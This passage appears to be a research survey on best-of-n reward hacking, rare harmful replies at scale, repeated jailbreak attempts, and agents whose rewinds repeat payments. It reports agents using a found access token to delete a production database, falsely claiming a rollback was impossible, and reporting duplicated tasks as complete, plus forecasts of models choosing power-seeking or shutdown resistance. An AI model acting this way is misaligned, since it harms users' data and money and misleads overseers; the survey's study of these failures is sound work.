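Adding tests helps most when the new tests catch mistakes the earlier ones missed. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) uses a model to find test inputs that distinguish between candidate programs. The method's results kept improving as the number of inputs grew, while those of two other methods leveled off earlier.

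But extra tests may do little when the task description contains a false assumption, because tests based on the same assumption as the program cannot expose the mistake. *Verification Trap* (2026) measures how often a system choosing among 64 candidate programs picks a wrong one even though a correct one is available. For tasks with false assumptions, increasing the number of model-written tests from 5 to 30 did not change this rate on HumanEval+ and lowered it by only 2.6 points on MBPP.

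More detailed checking also has limits. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a checker that proposes errors in a solution and then votes on whether they are real. As it examined solutions in finer detail, it rejected more of the wrong ones, but the improvement leveled off.

Following the majority of several AI judges can make accepted answers less likely to be correct. Suppose one in five wrong answers convinces 75% of judges, the other wrong answers convince none, and every correct answer convinces 90%. A single judge then accepts 15% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones, while the majority of a very large panel accepts 20% of wrong answers and nearly all correct ones. If half of all answers are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 86% with one judge to 83% with the panel.

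Iyengar shows that this happens whenever majority voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. It happened with real judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

### Limiting the number of tries

Limiting n takes little compute and needs no new checker, but someone has to choose the limit. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a small set of tasks with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 attempts each. It estimates how often the model succeeds and how often the checker is wrong, then chooses how to divide a budget between models, attempts and checks. On new tasks, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule Iyengar tested lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. *Inference-Time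 Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a similar tool, HedgeTune, for choosing n or other sampling settings.

A single limit on tries is still a compromise between tasks. In the mixed example, three tries was best overall, but on the solvable tasks alone every further try would have been worth making. Stopping at three leaves 5.5% of those tasks without an accepted answer. Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know in advance when more samples will start to hurt, especially for an individual prompt.

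### Requiring agreement

An answer that several attempts reach is less likely to be a rare one that the reward model has overrated. Majority voting picks the most common answer without using the reward model's scores. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses both frequency and scores. It discards every answer whose share of the samples falls below a threshold, then picks the highest-scoring answer that remains.

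The researchers tested it on MATH-500 with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, drawing 500 samples per problem. Best-of-n solved 83.6% of the problems and majority voting solved 86.4%. Best-of-Majority solved between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold, so its best result beat majority voting by only five problems. On AIME24, a harder competition test, best-of-n tended to get worse as the number of samples rose from 100 to 2,000. Best-of-Majority held up better and beat both other methods from 200 samples onwards.

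Agreement helps only if the correct answer is common enough. Di and colleagues prove that majority voting can keep failing even with unlimited samples, because several wrong answers may each be more common than the right one. Their method discards answers whose frequency falls below a threshold, so a threshold of 1.5% would discard a correct answer that appears in 1% of samples. In their proof, the threshold is three quarters of the probability of the correct answer, which a user would not normally know. The method also has to recognize when two answers are the same, which is easier for the final number in a mathematics problem than for an essay or a long program.

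The threshold matters less when the user can submit more answers. With ten submissions per problem on MATH-500, the strictest threshold gave 89.8%, compared with 90.0% for best-of-n.

### Penalizing unusual answers

Another approach is to distrust high scores for answers unlike those the model usually gives. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtract from each answer's score a penalty based on that error.

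The tests used Llama 3.2 3B with up to 512 samples per problem. The penalty network was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. The other test, BIG-Bench Hard, covers a wide range of reasoning tasks.

| Selection by | GSM8K, highest accuracy | GSM8K, 512 samples | BIG-Bench Hard, highest accuracy | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
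| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, but it cannot fix a reward model that is unsuited to the task. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy still fell by 7.5 points with the penalty, and ignoring the reward model worked better.

A milder remedy, soft best-of-n, chooses at random but favors answers with higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on robot-control models, with 75 candidates and four levels of preference for high scores. No single level was best at both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety-constraint violations under every kind of scoring error.

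Huang and colleagues also choose at random, but they limit how much selection can increase any answer's probability. Their method gives no weight to answers below a threshold score, and above it the weight rises in proportion to the score. They prove that, with the right setting, the method's worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, and that this guarantee holds as n grows. With Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, the method raised accuracy by 0.9% when OASST scored the answers, whereas best-of-n lowered it. When ArmoRM scored them, the method raised accuracy by 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-n did. Many of the differences across all their tests were not statistically significant.

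Such a limit also restricts bold answers that are correct. If selection can make an answer at most five times as likely, a flawed answer the model gives once in a thousand tries will be selected at most 0.5% of the time. But a correct answer the model gives 5% of the time will be selected at most 25% of the time, however many samples the user draws.

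## A rare harmful reply in a service that answers at scale

Most chatbot replies go straight to a user, without anyone generating several and picking the best. When a service answers a billion requests a day this way, even a very rare kind of harmful reply will reach a user sooner or later.

Suppose each reply is harmful with probability p, independently of the others. All n replies are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one harmful reply has the same form as pass@k:

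1 − (1 − p)^n

The average number of harmful replies is np, which is a different quantity. The table takes p to be one in a million.

| Replies (n) | Average number of harmful replies (np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

If each of n replies has probability p of being harmful, the expected number of harmful replies is np. This is close to the chance of at least one harmful reply when np is small, but not when np reaches 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as equal in its example of a million queries a day. With np at 1, such a service would have no harmful reply on 37% of days, exactly one on another 37%, and two or more on 26%.

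The average number of harmful replies is np even if the replies are not independent, but the formula for the chance of at least one assumes independence. Suppose a faulty update causes a hundred harmful replies on one day in a hundred and none on the others. The average is still one a day, but the chance of any harmful reply on a given day is only 1%.

Ordinary tests are too small to find such rare events. If p is one in a million, a thousand test replies have a 0.1% chance of including a harmful one. A developer who wants 95% confidence that p is no higher than one in a million needs about three million test replies with no harmful ones. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also makes the point that behavior that is almost impossible to observe in testing will occur often enough to matter in public use.

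### Why a few requests cause most of the harm

Requests differ greatly in how likely they are to get a harmful reply. If request i has probability p_i and the service answers each request once, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the aggregate risk in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The average number of harmful replies is the sum of all the p_i, so a few large values can outweigh many small ones.

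Suppose that out of a million requests, 100 each have a 1% chance of a harmful reply and the rest each have a one-in-a-billion chance. The 100 risky requests cause one harmful reply on average, and the other 999,900 together cause 0.001. A test of 1,000 requests drawn at random would include a risky request only about 10% of the time, and even then the reply to that request would probably be harmless.

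The prompts least likely to succeed on a single attempt matter more when someone tries the same prompts many times. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analyzed repeated attempts to get around models' refusals (jailbreaking) on 159 harmful prompts. On each prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts. But for most models, the average of this chance over all prompts fell much more slowly, because a few prompts had a tiny chance of success per attempt.

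If the chance that an attempt succeeds were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, the average chance that all k attempts fail would be 1/(k + 1). That is 9% after ten attempts, compared with 0.1% if every prompt had a 50% chance. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law like this one only if enough prompts have a chance of success close to zero. Results for Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law, which they attribute to the attacks succeeding on every prompt within the number of attempts allowed.

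### Ten thousand replies to the same request

Angell and colleagues measured how often models that usually refuse harmful requests eventually answer them. They used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a test set whose requests range from help posting fake reviews of a rival bar to help poisoning a neighbor's dog. They added no wording meant to get around refusals.

The researchers first took one reply per request from each of five open-weight models, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Then they sampled 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1. Another model, trained as a judge, scored every reply from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted replies scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

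| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% in the last column is the share of requests for which at least one of Llama-3.1-8B's 10,000 replies was harmful, not the share of all replies that were harmful. A request with a p of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of counting, even though someone who asks it once will almost always get a harmless reply. Someone who repeats a request to get a harmful reply is an acceptor who selects for harm.

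Drawing more replies can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers drew few replies per request, but to more when they drew a thousand.

The researchers used a different sampling method for each column, as well as a different number of replies. A request could have a 30% chance of a harmful reply at temperature 1 and still get a refusal every time under greedy decoding. However, when they sampled 100 random replies to each request in a subset of 100, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to only 11% of the requests. Most of the rise to 74.0% therefore probably comes from repetition beyond 100 tries rather than from the change in sampling method.

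The judge's mistakes also add up. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would have a 63% chance of marking a safe request as unsafe after 10,000 replies. The judge seems to be more accurate than this on Olmo's replies. If it had wrongly flagged more than about one in 50,000 of them, spread evenly over the requests, those errors alone would have marked more than 17.9% of requests as unsafe. But its error rate could be higher on other models' replies. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. A judge can also miss harmful replies, which would make the figures too low.

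The five models are small, and the researchers tested only single replies, without a separate reasoning stage or a longer conversation. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the larger models behind the biggest services, which may also filter requests and replies. They do show that one refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse.

### Estimating the probability with fewer replies

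Drawing 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduced the compute needed by altering each model to give harmful replies more often, then correcting for the alteration, a method called importance sampling. They weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to give it, divided by how likely the altered model was to give it. If half of the altered model's replies are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original, the estimated rate of harmful replies for the original is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

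With 500 replies, the method could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time. The method's estimates usually agreed with the results of 10,000 ordinary replies, but those results cannot confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model.

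Rewording a request often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. The researchers had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 versions of each of 309 requests, without asking it to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst new one. If users chose among the 26 wordings at random, that version alone would bring the average chance to about 1%, however safe the others were.

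The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high by chance, so the researchers checked the results by sampling directly. Of the 100 requests in the subset, 11% got a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B within 100 tries with the original wording, and 61% did with the worst rewording. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often random inputs make a particular token the model's top choice, using very small models with one, two or four layers. The events it studies have probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before.

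Parulekar and Liu's method often beat the best existing one when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the existing method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. They conclude that the choice of method should depend on how it will be used. Auditors checking for catastrophic risks might accept more false alarms to miss fewer real dangers.

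### Predicting the worst of 90,000 requests

A developer also needs to know about requests that nobody has tested. If a share s of requests have a p above some threshold, the chance that n new requests include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − s)^n. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to estimate s and predicted the results for the other 70% fairly accurately. Prediction was probably easier because they split the rewordings at random, so both parts likely included versions of the same requests.

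This method cannot predict requests more dangerous than any in the test set. Jones and colleagues tried to predict them by extrapolating the pattern among the most dangerous requests they had tested. They call the probability that a request produces a given behavior its elicitation probability, which can be one in 10,000 even if the model refuses the request in every test.

The forecast uses extreme-value theory and assumes that each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10^-6 among 100 requests and 10^-4 among 1,000, so the exponent shrinks in size by a third, from -6 to -4. Shrinking it by another third gives -2.67 for 10,000 requests, a probability of about one in 460. A further third gives -1.78 for 100,000 requests, or about one in 60.

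The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). If the assumption holds, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above a given value falls linearly as that value rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

To test the method, researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of information about dangerous chemicals or biological agents. They then measured how likely each request was to get several Claude models to reveal the information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest of these probabilities among 90,000 requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

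Across all the test set and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

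The researchers also forecast the aggregate risk for up to 500,000 requests. With 1,000 test requests, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude. They found that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single request had a high elicitation probability.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which the researchers could calculate without drawing any replies. A model can give the same information in many other words, so this measure misses most ways of revealing it. In a smaller experiment, the researchers drew 100 to 500 replies per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a key term appeared. Forecasts for up to 10,000 requests were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no test request had a probability above 50% but a later one did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

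In another experiment, the researchers varied the standing instructions that tell a model what kind of assistant to be. They forecast the highest probability that the model would choose a misaligned answer, such as seeking power or resisting a shutdown. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The questions were multiple-choice, so the answers may not predict what the model would do in practice.

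Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set. Forecasting for a billion requests from a test of 1,000 would mean extending the line to a million times the size of the test set. They think the method could do this, but checking it would be too expensive. They also assume users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers, which may not hold if users adapt their requests to what works. The rewording results show how much a small change in wording can matter.

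### Does near-certain harm call for more caution?

If every reply helps a different user, the total benefit grows with the number of replies, as does the expected harm. A service with ten million users is almost certain to cause some harm, but that alone is not a reason for it to take fewer risks per reply than a service with a thousand users.

Suppose a cautious policy refuses doubtful requests and is worth 0.7 units per reply, with no risk of harm. A bold policy answers them and is worth 1 unit per reply, but one reply in a million does 200,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.2 units per reply, so the bold policy is worth 0.8 per reply on average. Over n replies, the expected total is 0.8n for the bold policy and 0.7n for the cautious one. The bold policy is therefore better for any number of replies, whether the service sends one, when harm is very unlikely, or ten million, when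 harm is almost certain.

If the size of the harm were 400,000 instead, the bold policy would be worth only 0.6 per reply, and the cautious policy would be better at any scale, including for a single reply. The better policy depends on how the size of the harm multiplied by its probability compares with the benefit. This comparison adds up gains and losses across people, so it ignores any special objection to harming one person for the benefit of others.

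The value lost to caution also grows with the number of users. In its published guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic writes that "unhelpfulness is never trivially" safe and that it considers the risks of overcaution just as real as those of harm. In the example, refusing doubtful requests loses 0.3 per reply, or 3 million over ten million replies.

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described the opposite mistake. He offered a colleague a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused but said he would accept a hundred such bets, because he would then be almost certain to come out ahead. He was right about the odds, since a hundred bets gain $5,000 on average and lose money only about once in 2,300 times. But the worst possible loss also grows from $100 to $10,000.

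Samuelson proved that someone who would refuse the bet at every level of wealth they might reach should also refuse any number of such bets. In a series of 100, they would refuse the last bet because, after the first 99, it is just a single bet. The 99th then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. They should therefore refuse the whole series, even if it has a high chance of an overall gain. By the same argument, if one more bet is always worth taking, so is any number of them, even if the series has a high chance of causing some harm.

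The condition about every level of wealth matters. Ross (1999) showed in *Adding Risks* that refusing a single good bet but accepting a long series of them can be consistent with maximizing expected utility, and is quite usual. Whelan shows in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* that people who become less averse to a given risk as they get richer will accept a given number of favorable bets once their wealth is above a threshold. Scale can therefore change the best choice when the results of earlier bets affect how much later ones matter.

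Repetition makes the average result more predictable but the total more spread out. As Ross explains, the law of large numbers applies to averages, not sums. If the chance p of a harmful reply is one in a million, a service that gives a billion replies will produce about 1,000 harmful ones, usually within about 60 of that number. The harm becomes fairly predictable, while the risk to each user stays at one in a million per reply.

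### When scale changes the best choice

Scale matters if a user receives several replies but uses only one. Extra replies then add little benefit, as extra attempts did for the player who reloaded a saved game, but each one the user reads can still do harm. Suppose showing two drafts instead of one raises the bold policy's benefit from 1 to 1.05 and doubles its expected harm from 0.2 to 0.4. Its net value falls to 0.65, which is now lower than the cautious policy's.

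Even if every reply helps a different user, scale matters when one harm affects how bad the next one is. The table shows how much more total value the bold policy has than the cautious one under four assumptions.

| Cost of harm | 100,000 replies | 1 million replies | 10 million replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every harm costs 200,000 | +10,000 | +100,000 | +1 million |
| The first costs 200,000, and each later one costs 200,000 more than the one before | +9,000 | 0 | −9 million |
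| The first costs 200,000 and ends the service | +6,000 | −194,000 | −6.2 million |
| The first costs 200,000, and later ones cost nothing | +11,000 | +174,000 | +2.8 million |

In the second row, each harm makes the next one worse, as might happen if repeated failures destroy public trust. In the third, the first harm also ends all the service's future benefits, so a service with more users left to serve has more to lose. Both cases favor caution at a large scale. The fourth row favors boldness instead. For example, once a reply has revealed a secret to everyone, revealing it again may do no further damage.

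A service may also have to be more cautious if even one harmful reply is intolerable. Parulekar and Liu give autonomous vehicles and medical infrastructure as examples where a single failure can be unacceptable. If the operator will accept at most a 1% chance of any harm, the chance p that a given reply is harmful must be below about one in 100 million for a million replies, and below about one in 100 billion for a billion. The operator cannot show that a model meets either limit by directly sampling 10,000 replies.

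Setting such a limit is different from maximizing expected value. Samuelson mentions someone too poor to bear any loss, who would refuse the hundred bets however unlikely a loss was. That person would refuse a single bet too. The number of bets matters only to someone who will accept a small chance of disaster but not a larger one.

The p allowed by a limit on the total chance of harm also depends on whose replies are counted. If one company gives a million replies, a 1% limit requires a p of about one in 100 million. If ten companies give 100,000 replies each and each has its own 1% limit, p can be ten times higher. The public receives a million replies in both cases, so a limit that protects each company from scandal may not protect the public equally well.

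Scale also makes it worth spending more on reducing harm. Suppose a filter costs 50,000 to develop and cuts the bold policy's expected harm from 0.2 to 0.1 per reply, without blocking anything useful. It pays for itself after 500,000 replies. The filter may not be worth building for a service with a thousand users, but it is for one with ten million, which can also afford far more testing to find the requests that cause most of the harm.

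## Rewinding an agent that has already acted on the outside world

A chatbot's reply has no effect until someone reads it, but an agent can send money, email customers or delete a database in the middle of an attempt. If the attempt then fails, rewinding the agent does not undo those actions.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a random reference number and orders the transfer, and the bank pays. The agent then asks another service to confirm the receipt, and a malformed response crashes the agent. The software running the agent automatically restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The restored agent has no record of having paid, so it makes up a new reference number and sends Bob another $500.

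A checkpoint can cover the agent's conversation, its workspace files and the memory of running programs, but not a bank's accounts, a customer's inbox or a database on someone else's server. Restoring it does not undo payments the agent made, messages it sent or records it deleted from an external database.

Banks and other services already have a defense against repeated requests. A program attaches a unique reference number, called an idempotency key, to each request. If the connection fails and it's unclear whether the request arrived, the program sends the same request again with the same number. A service that has already received that number returns the earlier result instead of acting twice.

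When an ordinary program retries a payment, it repeats the request exactly, using a saved reference number, so the bank can recognize the duplicate. A restored language model writes the request again from scratch, and even at temperature 0, small rounding differences in the hardware can change what it writes. If it generates a new random reference number, that number will almost never match the first, so the bank records two separate payments that both look legitimate.

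Zheng and colleagues tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model, and a simulated bank that detects repeated reference numbers. All ten runs restored from a checkpoint paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. If the true rate were below 74%, ten duplicates in ten runs would happen less than 5% of the time. But the researchers used only one model and put the checkpoint just before the payment, where a restore is most likely to repeat it. The test therefore shows that restoring an agent can cause duplicate payments, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

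They also found reports of related problems in 12 frameworks for building or running agents. CrewAI users reported duplicate emails, and n8n users reported duplicate charges after retries. Google warns in its documentation for the Agent Development Kit that rewinding does not undo effects on outside systems. None of the 12 frameworks guarantees that an outside action happens exactly once.

### When the agent can still see its first attempt

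An agent that keeps its transcript can look up the reference number it sent with a request and use it again when retrying. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and software deployment. Some requests timed out, so the agent couldn't tell whether the action had happened. When Li let every service accept reference numbers, agents attached one in 98% of the episodes with faults, and the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. After delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original number caused a duplicate, while both retries that used a new number did.

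An agent without reference numbers can check whether an action happened before trying it again. The strongest models did this, and when an action had finished but its confirmation was lost, they repeated it in only 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and tried again, which caused a duplicate in 56% of episodes.

Li proves that checking alone cannot guarantee that an agent completes a task without duplicating an action. When a request times out, it may never arrive, or it may arrive after the agent has finished the task. The agent cannot tell these cases apart before it finishes, so a policy that always completes the task in the first case must resend the request in both. In the second case, the original request also arrives, which causes a duplicate.

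Waiting works if the agent knows that no request takes longer than, say, two minutes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited an hour before checking still created duplicates in 16% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes. Agents also rarely noticed their mistakes, and reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

Weaker models may not reuse reference numbers even when they can see them. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) gave OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b a tool that recognizes repeated reference numbers. In a pilot of 17 episodes, the tool did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave a new number to an operation it had already carried out.

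The main study covers crashes that occurred naturally. The agents worked in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and wrote short programs to shop, pay and send messages. If a program fails halfway, its earlier actions remain in effect, and the agent usually rewrites the program and runs it again. When the database confirmed that an action had taken effect before the crash, an estimated 25% of recoveries left harm behind (95% interval: 16% to 34%).

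Of the 30 harmful recoveries in the sample, 20 repeated an action, four destroyed existing data, and six took a wrong new action, such as ordering a product the user hadn't asked for. Reference numbers don't prevent a wrong action that happens for the first time. Some of these may have been ordinary planning mistakes that the agent would have made without a crash. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from the shopping app, and gpt-oss-20b produced more than half of them, so the rate could be quite different with other apps or models.

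### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Before an agent acts, it needs to know whether a rewind can reverse the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes and suggests how freely an agent should act in each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a file | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
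| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Making a booking with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside process, or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Sending private data to an outsider | Never act alone |

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if it has a full record of that state, it can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The agent can't reverse the payment to Bob in this way, even though the bank knows his old balance, because it has no authority to take the money back.

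An action's class can depend on the circumstances. Saving a copy of a private file before editing it can make the edit restorable, so preparation lets an agent take more risks. But restoring the copy can also erase changes made after the agent's edit, as it did in all four tests where someone had later edited a different paragraph. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one.

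Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that connect agents to outside services by how reversible their effects are. They put the 333 tools that cannot change anything in R0, and 115 of the other 203 in R4. These are draft ratings made with AI assistance. One of the two reviewed 148 of the ratings, also with AI assistance, and changed 73 of them, moving 67 to a less reversible class.

Asking permission for everything at R2 or above would be a burden. In 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, one version of this policy would have interrupted the agent 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run.

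Little research on agents deals with recovery. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 offered any kind of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. They point out that an agent often can't literally undo its effects on the outside world, because it doesn't own what it changed. They propose linking every outside action to the records that led to it, so that someone who later finds a false record knows which actions to repair.

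### A deleted production database

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental firms. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

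The volume held the live database. The founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single request deleted the database and the volume's backups in nine seconds.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that gave it full control of the Railway account. A person who deletes a volume through Railway's website has 48 hours to change their mind, but the agent sent its request directly to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume at once. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another volume deleted that month, a Railway employee told the customer that deletions made this way were immediate and permanent.

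Yet PocketOS got its data back. Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered all of it. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site for every customer, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Tom's Hardware quotes Crane confirming the recovery on 27 April and also reports that the data apparently came back in full. TechRepublic mentions a restoration from a three-month-old backup, which probably describes an earlier stage of the recovery.

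Even with the recovery, the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the incident. Meanwhile, Crane began rebuilding records from payments, calendars and emails, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion looked like R4 in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme but turned out to be closer to R3, because PocketOS could reverse it only with Railway's help. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface.

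Agents can also be wrong about what a rollback can restore. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes an earlier case in which a Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database and told him a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back.

### Holding, replaying and compensating

Without a remedy, retrying an act until the first win is worth G − c/p, as in the saved game, where G is the prize, p the chance of winning and c the expected lasting harm per attempt. If a remedy reduces the harm left by each failed attempt from c to k, the act is worth

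G − c − k(1 − p)/p

because (1 − p)/p attempts fail on average before one succeeds. The successful attempt still causes its own harm c.

The table applies this to the saved game's bold act (a 50% chance of 10) and its riskiest act (a 2% chance of 20), again with c = 0.5.

| Harm left by each failed attempt (k) | Value of the bold act | Value of the riskiest act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (all of it) | 9.0 | −5.0 |
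| 0.25 | 9.25 | 7.25 |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| 0 | 9.5 | 19.5 |

The bold act fails once on average before it succeeds, so the remedy hardly matters for it. The riskiest act fails 49 times on average, and it becomes the better choice once k falls below about 0.21.

Holding outside actions until someone accepts the attempt can reduce k to zero. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel agent program that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The system makes the reservations immediately because the agent needs the real confirmations to continue, but it holds the email and gives the agent a placeholder reply. If the flight falls through, the system discards the email and cancels the reservations. When an agent tries several plans in parallel, the system releases the held actions of the chosen plan and discards those of the others.

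In a test with 1,000 emails, Atomix held back all 500 invalid ones and sent all 500 valid ones. This works only if someone has correctly marked sending an email as irreversible. Holding actions back also doesn't help when the checker accepts a failed attempt. If the checker passes every success and 5% of failures, 71% of the attempts it accepts for the riskiest act are failures, and their outside actions go ahead.

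*Cordon* (2026) explains that an early check can block an action before it does damage, while a later one can examine more of what the agent has done but may come too late. It therefore puts a boundary around the whole task, before any irreversible action becomes final.

Another remedy is to log outside actions and reuse the recorded results. Zhuang and colleagues restore the steps before a checkpoint from a log without running them again, so a rewind cannot repeat them. But this does not cover the payment to Bob, which came after the checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues propose that a separate model compare each new request with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and times. If the amount and recipient match, the software returns the old confirmation instead of paying again. If the recipient differs, it blocks the request until the agent explicitly starts a new branch. Zheng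 and colleagues have not built this system, so nobody knows how often the comparison would be wrong.

A log removes the harm of repeating an action but not the harm of taking a different one. If half of retries repeat the earlier outside action and the other half take a new, equally harmful one, k is 0.25 and the bold act is still the better choice. An agent with a log can therefore vary its private work freely between attempts, as long as it keeps its outside actions the same.

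Comparing requests by their content can also block actions that the user wants, since someone may owe Bob two separate payments of $500. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that matching by content would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 episodes it would also have matched actions the task required, such as putting a product back in the cart after emptying it.

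Compensation means taking a further action to offset an earlier one, such as cancelling a booking or refunding a payment. Some effect of the earlier action usually remains. A hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it, because the customer was still charged. Cancellations can also fail. If 1% of them do, there is a 39% chance that 49 failed attempts, each with a booking to cancel, will leave at least one unwanted booking. An agent that doesn't know exactly what it has done may also undo things it didn't do. In three of the recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov studied, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run.

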